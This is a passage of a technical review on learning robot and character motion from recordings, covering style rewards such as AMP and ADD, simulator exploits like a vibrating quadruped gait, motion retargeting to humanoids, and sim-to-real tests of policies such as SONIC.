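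All three policies sent the joints' PD controllers new target angles 30 times a second. A policy that alternates between two distant targets can therefore shake a leg up to 15 times a second with large torques, and the task reward doesn't penalize this.

Escontrela and colleagues write that the policy exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. That is plausible, because contact calculations are least reliable for hard, rapid impacts. But vibration can also move real objects, such as toys that buzz across a table on bristles. The gait may have exploited the simulator's contact calculations, a body model that allowed more torque and speed than the A1's motors can deliver, or both. The 2022 paper reports no run with a shorter time step and no comparison of the torques with the motors' limits, so we can't tell which.

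### How the recordings become a reward

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) developed the style reward for animated characters in *AMP*, short for adversarial motion priors. AMP trains a discriminator alongside the policy, as Merel and colleagues had done, but uses a different loss and reward.

The discriminator receives two successive moments of movement. For each moment, the program lists the speed and rotation rate of the pelvis, the angle and speed of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. The discriminator turns these numbers into a single score, D. Training pushes D towards 1 for recorded motion and towards −1 for simulated motion by minimizing

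loss = average of (D − 1)² over recorded motion + average of (D + 1)² over simulated motion + gradient penalty

A discriminator that separates the two perfectly has a loss of 0, apart from the penalty. If it can't separate them at all, the best it can do is output 0 for everything, which gives a loss of 1 + 1 = 2.

The policy's style reward is

style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

| Discriminator's score | Calculation | Style reward |
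|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 1 − 0.25 × 0² | 1 |
| D = 0 | 1 − 0.25 × 1² | 0.75 |
| D = −1 | 1 − 0.25 × 2² | 0 |

It may seem odd that a score of 0 earns three quarters of the maximum. Suppose a movement makes up a share p of the recordings and a share q of the character's own motion. Ignoring the gradient penalty, the score that minimizes the loss is

D = (p − q) ÷ (p + q)

If the character moves exactly like the recordings, p equals q for every movement, so D is 0 and the reward is 0.75. A movement earns more only if it is more common in the recordings than in the character's motion. The style reward for a given movement therefore changes as the character's motion changes, and two policies can earn the same reward from different discriminators and still differ in quality.

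The gradient penalty stops the discriminator's score from changing too sharply near recorded motion:

gradient penalty = 5 × average of (slope of D)² over recorded motion

The slope is how fast D changes as the movement's features change. A slope of 0.1 adds only 0.05 to the loss, but a slope of 2 adds 20, far more than the classification errors normally add. Without the penalty, the score could still be rising steeply at the recorded motion, and training would push the policy past it toward higher reward. Peng and colleagues judged the penalty the most important part of the method. When they removed it, performance swung widely during training and the final motion had visible flaws.

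The program also shows the discriminator simulated motion from earlier rounds of training, so that it doesn't specialize in the policy's latest habits.

### Style against speed

For the robot dog, Escontrela and colleagues combined the two rewards as

reward = 0.65 × style reward + 0.35 × task reward

Suppose the task reward has a maximum of 1 and the commanded speed is 0.4 m/s. A vibrating gait that is 0.02 m/s too fast and has a style score of −1, which gives no style reward, earns 0.35 × 0.98 = 0.34 points per action. A dog-like gait that is 0.04 m/s too slow and has a style score of 0, which gives a style reward of 0.75, earns 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.96 = 0.82. The vibrating gait gains less than 0.01 points by being closer to the commanded speed and loses 0.49 for style. With these figures, the dog-like gait would earn more if the style weight, here 0.65, were anything above about 0.03.

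The discriminator's inputs include joint speeds, so it can easily distinguish rapid shaking from the dog's movements even when the legs stay close to a normal pose. The inputs do not include torque or foot forces, so the policy was not directly rewarded for its low cost of transport, which makes that result useful evidence.

The policy also worked on a physical A1. It paced at low speed, moving both legs on one side together, and switched to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s. It steered through a course with sharp turns.

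### What the comparison isolates

Escontrela and colleagues ran the vibrating policy only in simulation because they considered it too violent for the robot. This was a sensible precaution given the policy's torques and motor speeds, but it meant the experiment did not measure how the exploit fails on a real robot. The experiment did show that a different reward led to a different gait in the same simulator, and that the gait learned from recordings works on hardware.

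Recordings were not necessary to stop the vibration either. Compared with the task reward alone, adding the 13 hand-written terms achieved 92% to 96% of the reduction in cost of transport that the recordings did. The cost with recordings was still a fifth to a third lower than with the hand-written terms. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that evolution made dogs efficient and that the policy learned some of this efficiency from the clips. But they tested only one set of hand-chosen weights, and a larger torque penalty might have narrowed the gap.

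Domain randomization also complicates the comparison. The program varied friction between 0.35 and 1.65, added or removed up to 1 kilogram of body mass, changed the motor gains by up to 15% and randomly shoved the robot. The paper describes this as part of the general training procedure and includes no results without it. If all three policies were trained this way, the vibrating gait worked across the whole range of friction and mass, which suggests that randomization alone could not prevent it. The robot's success could then depend on the style reward, the randomization or both together.

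The policy trained on recordings may also have benefited from starting its attempts in poses taken from the dog clips. DeepMimic's tests had already shown that starting poses strongly affect what a character learns. The paper does not report whether the other two policies started the same way. Training all three from the same poses, with and without randomization, would separate these effects.

### One clip or a whole style

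Under DeepMimic's reward, a robot that tracks a clip of a dog pacing at 1 m/s loses reward if it slows down for a command of 0.4 m/s. AMP doesn't align the robot with a clip, so any short movement that resembles some part of the recordings earns reward. The German Shepherd's clips contain pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place, but not the commanded speeds. The robot still came within 10% of those speeds.

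This freedom also lets a character combine clips. In one of Peng and colleagues' tests, a humanoid had to walk up to a target and hit it. Some recordings showed walking and others showed punching, but none showed both. The policy learned to walk until it was close enough and then punch.

In another test, a humanoid had to move at a target speed between 1 and 5 m/s. When trained on 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, it earned 90% of the possible task reward and changed gait with speed. With walking clips alone it earned 46%, because it never learned to run, and with running clips alone it earned 63%. The range of the recordings limited what the character could do, even though the task reward did not depend on gait.

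This freedom makes the copying less accurate. In the 2021 tests, the average position error for a backflip was 15.0 centimetres with AMP and 7.6 with tracking. For walking it was 3.0 and 1.8. The program aligned each motion with the recording before measuring, to allow for differences in timing. In Peng's *MimicKit* tests, which did not align the motions and also counted the position of the pelvis, the error for walking was 13.2 centimetres with AMP and 0.9 with DeepMimic. Much of that larger gap may be due to the AMP character being at a different point in its stride from the recording.

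### Copying only part of the recordings

A policy can also earn a style reward while imitating only a few of the recorded behaviours. Peng and colleagues report that AMP is prone to this problem, called mode collapse.

The formula for D shows that the reward discourages this, but only up to a point. Suppose half of the recordings show walking and half show running, and the character only walks. For walking, p is 0.5 and q is 1, so D is −0.33 and the style reward is 0.56. A character that did both equally would earn 0.75. Running would at first earn nearly 1, because the character never does it. But a policy that can't yet run doesn't get this reward, and its attempts may end in falls, so it can remain at 0.56 even though a higher score is possible.

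According to Li and colleagues, one remedy is to label the clips and give the label to both the policy and the discriminator, so that a policy asked to run can't earn reward by walking. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) applies a similar idea to a humanoid robot that has to avoid flying objects. The paper uses 90 clips of people dodging and trains a separate discriminator for each of four directions. When the robot has to escape to the left, only the discriminator for leftward dodges determines the style reward, which still follows the 2021 formula. Each direction includes several styles, so a policy that always dodged left in the same way would still earn reward.

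### Shuffles and frozen poses

Some characters trained with AMP avoided the difficult movement. When trained to imitate a front flip, the humanoid shuffled forwards and stayed on its feet. Its average position error was 42.5 centimetres, the largest among the 14 humanoid motions. Later methods based on DeepMimic can end an attempt when the character strays too far from the current frame of the recording, but AMP doesn't track a current frame.

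When Peng and colleagues removed joint and body speeds from the discriminator's inputs, a character that should have rolled across the floor held a fixed pose on the ground instead. Speed can in principle be calculated from two successive poses, but the discriminator didn't learn to use the difference between them well enough. Adding the speeds back reduced the problem.

A motion can also earn a high style reward when its timing is wrong. Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, give the example of a tennis player who makes a natural-looking swing at the wrong moment, so the ball doesn't land where it should.

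A style reward can also fail through discriminator saturation, which happens when the discriminator becomes too good. Early in training the policy moves badly, and the discriminator may score everything it does at about −1. The style reward is then close to 0 for both a terrible gait and a slightly better one, so the policy gets no guidance. Squared errors and the gradient penalty reduce saturation but do not prevent it.

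### A learned reward for exact copying

*Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) returned to tracking a particular clip but kept the discriminator. At each moment, the method (ADD) subtracts the character's positions, angles and speeds from those in the clip's current frame. The discriminator receives only these differences, and its sole example of good motion is a list of zeros, meaning a perfect match.

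The discriminator replaces DeepMimic's fixed weights with a learned way of combining the differences between the character's motion and the recording. As the character corrects its easy errors, training gives more weight to the differences that remain. The gradient penalty now applies to the character's errors instead of the recordings. Without a penalty, the discriminator could score a perfect match at 1 and everything else at 0, so the character's score would not rise as it got closer to a match.

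The table gives average position errors in centimetres for a simulated humanoid. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Motion | AMP | DeepMimic | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 26.7 | 11.1 | 6.2 |
| Spin-kick | 6.4 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| Parkour vault over boxes | 21.4 | 22.3 | 3.0 |
| Climb | 18.5 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Sideflip | 38.7 | 13.8 | 14.5 |
| Roll | 14.1 | 11.5 | 15.2 |
| Run | 16.3 | 1.3 | 16.5 |

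ADD's largest gain was on the vault. Its character cleared the boxes, while DeepMimic's tripped at them and then mimed running on the spot, much as the earlier humanoid had mimed its backflip on the floor. ADD's results also varied less between runs. For the backflip, the spread was 0.1 centimetres, compared with 5.4 for DeepMimic.

ADD's character still took shortcuts. It lay down and got up again instead of rolling, and stood still instead of doing a sideflip. ADD also did poorly at running, which DeepMimic copied almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because the pelvis position takes up only three numbers in a long list of differences, and the gradient penalty stops the discriminator from giving them enough weight. Ending an attempt when the pose strays too far would probably have prevented some of these failures, for DeepMimic as well as for ADD, but they had switched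 that rule off to make the comparison with AMP fair.

ADD can also replace a hand-written reward without any recordings, if the designer supplies target values instead of a target pose. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated Go1, another four-legged robot, using 12 objectives from Rudin and colleagues' framework. With the original hand-tuned reward, the robot moved jerkily and took small, shuffling steps. With ADD, it took longer strides and lifted its feet higher, but followed speed commands slightly less well. So hand-written terms like those that stopped the A1's vibration can still leave an unnatural gait.

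### Rewarding forces instead of poses

AMP's discriminator receives positions and speeds, but not the forces that produce them. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced these inputs with the speed of the centre of mass, the body's angular momentum, the forces under the feet and whether each foot is on the ground. Motion capture doesn't record most of these quantities, so they calculated reference motions with a simplified model of a walking robot. AMP's discriminator learned from full-body poses derived from the same motions.

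They then gave a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid sudden pushes from four directions, each of which changed its speed by 3 m/s.

| Training | Stayed up | Average recovery time | Speed error after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 5.5% | 10.52 s | 2.89 m/s |
| AMP | 73.4% | 4.76 s | 1.30 m/s |
| Style reward based on forces and momentum | 91.4% | 2.48 s | 0.84 m/s |

Falls count as fixed penalties in the last two columns, so part of the improvement there reflects fewer falls. After one sideways push, though, the AMP robot stayed up and regained its speed but kept rocking by 10 to 15 degrees for almost two seconds. The robot trained on forces and momentum settled to within 3 degrees in 1 to 1.5 seconds.

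Some of the new inputs mattered more than others. Without the signal showing which feet were on the ground, the success rate fell to 30.5%, and without angular momentum it fell to 45.3%. Removing the foot forces lowered it only to 82.0%.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their reward no longer enforces natural joint movement. A robot could keep its momentum and foot forces close to the reference while its arms moved strangely, so the loophole may have moved from forces back to poses. They suggest combining the two kinds of reward. They also note that they did not test AMP with high-quality human recordings, and their trials on a physical G1 were demonstrations without measurements.

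### Replacing the discriminator or its examples

Cheng and colleagues remove the discriminator. They train a generative model on human motion and then freeze it. During the robot's training, the program blends the last 0.2 seconds of movement with random noise, and the model turns the result back into human-like motion. If the robot's arm is at an odd angle, the cleaned-up version will usually have it at a more natural one. The robot earns more reward the closer its movement is to this version.

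This gives the designer an explicit reference to inspect, and no clip has to match the robot's timing. The model can also use information about the task. In tennis, it received the time until contact and where the ball would be hit, and a single policy learned both forehand and backhand strokes. Neither the task reward alone nor a version of the model without this information produced a policy that could do both. The policies also ran on a physical G1 robot.

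When an AMP policy finds an odd movement that scores well, the discriminator trains on examples of it and lowers its score. A frozen model does not keep training, so if it returns an odd movement almost unchanged, the robot can keep earning full reward for it.

*PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the discriminator but changes what it learns from. Recordings converted to a robot's body can have feet that slide or sink into the floor, which the simulated robot can't reproduce. A discriminator can learn to tell the recordings from the robot's motion by these flaws alone, however well the robot moves, and then it saturates. PDM therefore trains two policies side by side, one to track the recordings and one to perform the task, and the discriminator compares their motions. Its examples of good movement then come from a body that obeys the simulator's physics.

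In simulation, the discriminator's scores for the two policies converged without early saturation. On a physical robot, the task policy kept the intended style while walking, recovered from disturbances, climbed obstacles of different heights and performed a flip on command. But because both policies train in the same simulator, the tracking policy could also rely on an error in the physics, and the discriminator would then treat the resulting motion as a good example.

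## Recordings that the simulated body cannot follow

A simulated character often can't move like the recorded person, however well it learns, because that person had longer legs, a different distribution of weight and a far more flexible body. Errors in the recording can also make the motion physically infeasible for the character. Tracking rewards and style rewards are both based on the assumption that the character can match the recording.

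*OmniTrack* reports how common such faults are in motions converted to the Unitree G1 humanoid. In about 10,000 clips from AMASS, a large motion-capture collection, part of the robot was inside the floor or another part of its body 67.7% of the time. In 40 clips from LAFAN1, a smaller collection, the figure was 20.3%. The robot floated about 3% of the time in each collection.

Some faults come from the recording itself. Small errors in a joint's measured angle become large errors in its speed. If a still knee's angle is measured 2 degrees too high in one frame and correctly in the next, at 30 frames a second the knee appears to turn at 60 degrees per second. Recordings also usually leave out furniture, so a person on a chair becomes a body sitting on air. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Tracking Easy*, remove many of these sitting clips by discarding any clip in which the robot's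 lowest foot averages more than 10 centimetres above the floor.

### Converting a motion to shorter legs

Suppose a person's thigh and shin are each 45 centimetres long, while the robot's thigh is 35 centimetres and its shin is 25. If we ignore the height of the foot, the person's hip is 90 centimetres above the floor when standing and the robot's is 60. The simplest conversion copies the person's joint angles and pelvis path, which puts the robot's pelvis at 90 centimetres and leaves its feet 30 centimetres above the floor.

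Multiplying the pelvis's path by 60/90, or two thirds, brings the standing robot down to the floor and reduces foot sliding. With the same joint angles, legs two thirds as long take a step of about 40 centimetres instead of 60. If the pelvis still moved 60 centimetres per step, the supporting foot would have to slide the other 20.

This correction is not enough once the legs bend. Suppose the person crouches with the thighs tilted 60 degrees forward from vertical and the shins 30 degrees back:

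person's hip height = 45 × cos 60° + 45 × cos 30° = 61.5 cm, which scales to 41.0 cm

reach of the robot's leg = 35 × cos 60° + 25 × cos 30° = 39.2 cm

The robot's feet are now 1.8 centimetres off the floor and nearly 7 centimetres too far forward. Inverse kinematics fixes this by calculating joint angles that put the foot where it should be. Here it tilts the thigh 51 degrees forward and the shin 41 degrees back. The foot is on the floor again, but the robot's joint angles no longer match the person's.

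Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, describe a full procedure of this kind, General Motion Retargeting (GMR). The user first pairs the person's body parts with the robot's, and the program aligns the two bodies' resting poses. It then calculates a target position for each part:

target = size factor × (part's scale × offset from pelvis + pelvis's scale × pelvis position)

The size factor adjusts for the height of the recorded person, and the separate scales allow for a robot with different proportions, such as short legs but long arms. GMR then applies inverse kinematics twice. The first pass matches the orientation of every part but the position of only the hands and feet, and the second refines the result using all the positions. For each frame, the solver starts from the previous frame's solution. Finally, GMR shifts the whole clip vertically so that its lowest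 point touches the floor.

Because of that last step, a single frame with a foot 5 centimetres too low raises the whole clip by 5 centimetres. An older method, PHC, uses a similar step, and Araújo and colleagues found that it left the robot floating 30 centimetres or more above the ground in some clips.

None of these steps accounts for forces, so even a perfect geometric match can be impossible to perform. A person who jumps and stays in the air for 0.4 seconds rises about 20 centimetres. Scaling the jump to two thirds of its size reduces the height to 13 centimetres but leaves the duration at 0.4 seconds. Gravity is just as strong for the robot, so its 13-centimetre jump lasts only 0.33 seconds and it would land while the reference was still in the air.

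### Poses estimated from video

Reference motion taken from ordinary video has further errors because a program has to estimate the pose. In *SFV*, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to copy acrobatics from YouTube clips. One neural network estimated where each joint appeared in the image, and another estimated the joints' rotations in three dimensions. Both networks treated every frame separately, so the motion jittered and sometimes jumped between poses. They also failed on upside-down people until the team added rotated images to their training data.

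To repair the motion, a program searched for a sequence of poses that minimized

loss = 10 × mismatch with the image positions + 100 × mismatch with the estimated rotations + 25 × movement between frames

The last term reduces jitter, but it penalizes all movement, so it could also slow down a genuinely fast kick.

This repair raised the imitation score from 0.404 to 0.658 for a front flip and from 0.391 to 0.464 for a handspring. Some starting poses were still hard to recover from because of remaining errors, such as jitter that gave the joints high speeds. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to choose better starting poses, which raised the two scores to 0.708 and 0.696.

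These scores measure how closely the character matches the reference motion, not the person in the video. For the spin-kick, the pose estimator missed how far the actor extended his leg, so the character learned the wrong kick and still scored 0.747.

### What a policy does with an impossible target

When the simulated body cannot reproduce the reference motion, no policy can earn the full reward. Training then favours the errors that reduce the weighted reward least, which may not be the errors the designer would choose.

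Suppose the reference floats 10 centimetres too high. Under DeepMimic's reward, a character that stays on the floor and matches every joint angle loses about 0.12 points for the position of its hands and feet and 0.01 for its centre of mass, so it still gets 0.87 out of 1. Hopping would bring the character closer to the reference for a moment, but the character would have to bend and straighten its legs out of time with the reference and then land safely.

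If the supporting foot in the recording slides 20 centimetres per step, the character is left with poor choices, such as dragging its own foot, adding small hurried steps or falling behind. A sudden jump in a recorded joint angle encourages a violent correction, which may appear as jitter. If one passage is impossible, the policy can skip it and still collect the reward for the rest, as Ma and colleagues' dancers did with turns that were difficult but possible.

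A physical robot also usually can't measure its exact position in the room. OmniTrack argues that such a robot can't tell which references are infeasible, so it keeps trying to follow them until it loses its balance. In the paper's simulated tests on fast motions, policies trained on uncorrected references often had unstable contacts with the floor and ran their motors at the torque limit before failing.

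### An invisible force on the pelvis

Yuan and Kitani (2020), in *Residual Force Control for Agile Human Behavior Imitation and Extended Motion Synthesis*, changed the physics instead of the reference. A humanoid's motors can turn its joints, but they can't push its pelvis through space without something to push against. In the equation of motion, τ is therefore zero for the pelvis's six degrees of freedom. Residual force control adds another term:

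M·a + c = τ + Jᵀ·f + η

Here η consists of three external forces and three external torques on the pelvis. The policy outputs them 30 times a second, along with the target joint angles. A version that applies forces to several body parts worked about equally well.

A force that comes from nowhere violates conservation of momentum. The swimmers that Sims evolved got free energy from a numerical error, but here the engine makes no mistake, and the designers break the laws of physics on purpose. They wanted to make up for the differences between a simple simulated body and a real dancer's. To discourage unnecessary use of the force, they added a bonus for keeping it small:

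reward = imitation reward + w × exp(−k × squared size of η)

The bonus equals w when there is no outside force and falls towards zero as the force grows. The policy can therefore lose at most w by using a large force. If that force improves the imitation reward by more than w, training will favour using it.

Yuan and Kitani tested the method on eight clips of ballet and acrobatics, with three training runs for each. The humanoid learned faster than with DeepMimic and reached higher imitation scores on all eight. It performed pirouettes and leaps that DeepMimic could not reproduce. In another test, a program predicted two seconds of everyday movement and the humanoid followed the prediction. Removing the outside force increased the average pose error by only 4%, so the force seems to matter much less for ordinary motion than for ballet.

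The humanoid could also sit down where the simulation had no chair, because the outside force held it up. A chair carries most of a sitting person's weight, about 590 newtons for someone of 60 kilograms, so this force is much more than a small correction. It may be acceptable in a film, but a close match to the recording no longer shows that the body could perform the motion. Yuan and Kitani acknowledge that a real robot can't generate such forces. They suggest using them only early in training, much as Yu and colleagues did with their helper forces, or measuring them to find where the body model needs improvement.

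*MotionAug* (Maeda and Ukita, 2022) kept the force but had a PD controller, rather than the policy, calculate it from the distance between the character and the reference. This cut the training time for a kick from about 30 hours to 9. According to *ReActor* (Müller, Serifi and colleagues, 2026), work on character control has since moved towards tracking without outside forces. *ReActor* itself uses the force again, but only to convert recordings to a robot's body. The policy that later controls the physical robot works without it.

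### Comparing retargeting methods by what a policy can learn

Araújo and colleagues tested how much the conversion matters. They converted 21 LAFAN1 clips, lasting from 5 seconds to about 2 minutes, to the G1 with GMR, PHC and a third method, ProtoMotions. They also used converted versions of the clips published by the robot's manufacturer, Unitree, which has not released its method. They trained a separate policy on each version of each clip, using the same rewards, and ran each policy 100 times in MuJoCo with noisy estimates of the robot's state and realistic timing delays.

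For 14 of the 21 clips, nearly every attempt succeeded whichever conversion they used. The largest differences were in four others:

| Clip | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree | Visible fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | PHC: body sinks into the floor |
| Dance 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | PHC: body sinks into the floor |
| Run, stop and go | 74% | 26% | 100% | 100% | ProtoMotions: legs pass through each other |
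| Dance 5 | 100% | 100% | 51% | 100% | GMR: waist angle jumps suddenly |

In one of the PHC dances, the body sank 60 centimetres into the floor. The comparison may be slightly unfair to PHC here, because Araújo and colleagues had shifted each PHC clip by the average height of the body's lowest point to correct floating, which can leave part of a clip below the floor.

The fault in GMR's version of Dance 5 barely showed in the training simulator, where the policy succeeded 96% of the time. It became obvious only in MuJoCo, though the noise and delays in that test may have contributed as much as the different engine.

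The starting frame also affected success. With Unitree's version of a turning motion, the success rate in MuJoCo rose from 47% to 100% when the reference began 49 frames later, in a pose the robot could reach safely. So some failures that look like retargeting errors may be caused by the starting pose.

A policy could also succeed without following the motion closely, because it only had to reach the end of the clip without its trunk straying too far in height or tilt. In the training simulator, the largest average position error for any clip was 106 centimetres with PHC's references and 13 centimetres with Unitree's.

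Araújo and colleagues designed GMR themselves, tested only one robot and one collection of recordings, and chose not to tune the rewards. They suspect that enough tuning and domain randomization could hide most retargeting faults, which would explain why earlier projects succeeded with flawed references.

### Turning recordings into simulated motion

Converting a recording geometrically doesn't guarantee that the robot can perform the result. OmniTrack therefore adds a stage in simulation, where a first policy tries to follow the converted recording. This policy has full information about the robot's position, speed and contacts, and the same torque limits as the real motors. The simulated robot's actual motion becomes the new reference. A second policy then learns to follow it using only measurements available on the physical robot.

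By OmniTrack's measures, this removed all of the floating and penetration, while moving the joints by only about 2 centimetres on average. To test the effect on learning, the team trained policies on different numbers of LAFAN1 clips and pushed the simulated robot at random:

| Clips used in training | Success with original references | Success with cleaned references |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 98.1% |
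| 20 | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| 40 | 88.2% | 92.6% |

The benefit was much larger for difficult motions. On 24 sequences with fast movement or complicated contacts, OmniTrack succeeded 84.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the best methods trained on the original references. But cleaning made almost no difference on about 16 hours of unfamiliar recordings, where OmniTrack succeeded 96.9% of the time and the best alternative 96.6%. The cleaned references also include which body parts touch the floor, and the second policy earns a small reward for making the same contacts, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information.

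In *SMR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether the simulated robot should follow converted joint angles. Their policies follow the positions, orientations and speeds of 15 points on the person's body, scaled to the robot, and find their own joint angles. They then train a neural network on the recorded simulations to convert new motion instantly.

They gave the same fixed controller references from several methods and tested it on 400 simulated motions. It completed 90.0% with GMR's references and 92.0% with those from Zhao and colleagues' method. When the network learned from simulated robots that had followed GMR's output, the controller completed 93.0%, compared with 97.0% when those robots had followed the person's body points. This suggests that cleaning a poor conversion fixes only part of the problem, because the simulated robot still copies the conversion's mistakes.

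Some faults return when a network replaces the simulation. The simulated robots collided with themselves 0.01% of the time, but the network's reference motions did so 1.79% of the time, because the network predicts poses without calculating contacts. This was still about half of GMR's rate of 3.53%.

Cleaning also removes some kinds of motion more than others. Gu and colleagues kept 89,686 of 145,933 simulated motions, or 61%, after checking them for falls, poor tracking, collisions and excessive effort. They kept 97% of the motions from 100STYLE, a collection of walking styles, but only 65% (26 of 40) of those from LAFAN1. Some of the rejected motions may be impossible for the robot, while others may have been too hard for the policies to learn. Either way, a controller trained on the cleaned collection gets less practice at difficult movement.

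### Errors that cleaning can add

Zhao and colleagues also clean their references in simulation, using the simulator and its policies as a proxy for ground truth. The references are therefore only as reliable as the simulator. OmniTrack and ReActor leave out domain randomization during cleaning, so the motion only has to work under one set of physical conditions.

For example, a robot running around a bend with a radius of 1 metre at 3 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 9 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.92. If the simulated floor has a coefficient of 1, the turn passes every check. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.5, the robot would slip, and a tracking reward would still favour copying the turn.

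Other shortcuts could also make a body-model exploit, or a deliberate breach of physics, part of the reference. *ULTRA* (2026) cleans its references with an idealized joint controller that responds faster and more strongly than the robot's. ReActor's outside force could leave behind a lean or a landing that the robot can't manage without it.

Maeda and Ukita measured a bias of this kind. They generated new examples of human movement, corrected them in a simulator and used them to train a program that predicts how people will move. The correction increased the program's error in predicting kicks 0.4 seconds ahead from 2.25 to 2.60 radians, summed over the joints. The error rose from 1.43 to 1.71 for walking and fell slightly for punches.

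They attributed the bias to differences between the simulated body and a real one, and trained a small network on pairs of real recordings and their simulated copies to correct it. This lowered the errors to 1.80 for kicks and 1.24 for walking, better than with no correction at all. However, the network adjusts each pose without physics, so it could bring back some of the faults the simulator removed. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the body model from those of the physics engine or the outside force.

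OmniTrack provides some evidence that such errors can stay small. Its second policy trains with varied friction, joint properties and pushes, so it can't rely entirely on the conditions used for cleaning. The team ran this policy in MuJoCo and on a physical G1 robot. Across six kinds of motion, from walking to cartwheels, the joint-angle errors were 1% to 18% larger on the robot than in MuJoCo. A reference that depended heavily on a fault in the training simulator would probably have caused a bigger difference. But the comparison covered only joint angles, the body's orientation and its rotation speed, not the forces under the feet. It is also only indirect evidence about the references, because it tested the final policy, which can depart from a bad reference. Replaying the cleaning stage in a second engine with different friction would test the references more directly.

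## Humanoid robots as a test of motion learned from recordings

Running a policy on a physical robot tests for body-model exploits as well as simulator exploits, because real motors have limits that a simulated body may lack. It doesn't test for unnatural motion, since a real robot can also walk with an ugly gait. Researchers also choose which policies to run, and published trials mostly involve ones that already looked safe in simulation. Nobody ran the vibrating policy on the real robot dog, for example.

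### SONIC's path from recordings to robot

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a single policy trained at NVIDIA to make the Unitree G1 humanoid follow almost any recorded motion, including motions not used in its training. The researchers started with about 700 hours of motion capture, adapted it to the robot's body, and removed motions the robot could not execute, such as climbing stairs and sitting on furniture. This left 611 hours in 317,189 clips.

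The reward has seven tracking terms, which compare the pelvis, the other links and their speeds with the recording. As in DeepMimic, each term shrinks exponentially as the squared error grows. Together they add up to at most 7 points. The largest term has a maximum of 2 points and compares the positions of the head, wrists and ankles. It still gives about 1.56 points if all five are 5 centimetres out of place.

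Five penalties discourage abrupt changes of command, joints pushed past their limits, contact with anything but the wrists and ankles, fast rotation of the head and wrists, and rapid acceleration of the ankle joints. The last two are aimed at shaking, and a rough calculation shows why a tracking reward needs them. Suppose the policy shakes one ankle joint by 0.1 radians 15 times a second. The foot stays close to its recorded position. If the reward compares 14 links, the tracking terms fall by only about 0.26 points. The joint's acceleration peaks at 0.1 × (2π × 15)², or about 888 rad/s², so the average ankle penalty is

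0.0000025 × 888² ÷ 2 ≈ 1 point

In this example, the penalty discourages vibration about four times as strongly as the resemblance to the recording does.

During training, the program also varied friction, the bounciness of contacts, the robot's centre of mass and the calibration of its joints. It pushed the robot at random and added errors to the reference motion. Training the largest version took seven days on 128 graphics processors. The finished policy runs on the robot's own computer and sends target angles to the joints' PD controllers 50 times a second.

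### How closely the robot matched the simulation

Luo and colleagues ran 124 motions, including dances, kicks, a high jump and a crouched walk, on a physical G1. They ran each motion once and compared it with the same motion in simulation.

| Measure | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Motions completed | 124 | 123 |
| Average position error | 22.3 mm | 25.7 mm |
| Error of the upper body | 21.8 mm | 22.2 mm |
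| Error of the feet | 29.0 mm | 53.7 mm |

A policy that relied heavily on false contact forces would have done much worse on the robot, so this is good evidence that these motions contain no major simulator exploit. One failure in 124 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. Foot error nearly doubled, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of placing feet precisely under real contact conditions.

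Many more motions can be tested more easily in a second physics engine. On 7,016 clips of unfamiliar kinds of movement, the policy succeeded 99.6% of the time in Isaac Lab, where it had trained, and 98.5% in MuJoCo. Its failures in simulation included a zombie-like crawl and sitting cross-legged, both of which need long, complicated contact with the floor.

SONIC's training setup builds on an earlier system, *BeyondMimic*, which used fewer penalties and much less data. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy for each recording, and many of the recordings were about three minutes long. They picked 25 of the 40 LAFAN1 recordings at random, and their policies completed all 25 in a second simulator. Their test area was too small for the full recordings, so they ran 29 difficult clips on a G1. The robot performed two cartwheels in a row and a jump with a 360-degree spin.

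Liao and colleagues did not report tracking errors for the robot, so their result can't be compared with SONIC's. They described occasional failures, which they traced to the robot's estimate of its own position and speed. The estimator assumes that only certain parts of the body touch the ground, and it drifts when the robot gets up from the floor. This gap between simulation and reality is unrelated to exploiting the physics.

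It is also unclear how much data such a policy needs. SONIC's success rate rose with the amount of data, but *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) reports training a strong general policy on about 3.5 hours of recordings, after removing infeasible, poor and repetitive clips. The two policies have not been compared on the same robot and test motions.

### Drift and low steps behind a small average error

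SONIC's position errors are measured relative to the pelvis, so they stay small even if the whole robot ends up in the wrong place. In *Holosoma-Tracker*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) filmed a G1 with motion-capture cameras to measure how far it ends up from its intended position. On four clips of turning, walking, crouched walking and squatting, each lasting 13.5 to 32 seconds, they compared a later release of SONIC with two policies of their own: Holosoma-Global, which can observe the robot's position in the room, and Holosoma-Local, which can't.

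| Policy | Body error relative to pelvis | Distance from reference at the end | Steps, relative to reference | Foot lift, relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONIC v1.1 | 29.4 mm | 1.22 m | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| Holosoma-Local | 28.7 mm | 1.15 m | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Holosoma-Global | 27.1 mm | 0.06 m | 1.30 | 1.04 |

With SONIC, the robot took 22% more steps than the reference, lifted its feet 28% less and finished more than a metre from where the reference ended, yet its average body error was under 3 centimetres. A low step barely raises this average. If a foot rises 7.2 centimetres instead of 10, the 28-millimetre error, averaged over 14 body parts, adds only 2 millimetres, and only at the top of the step.

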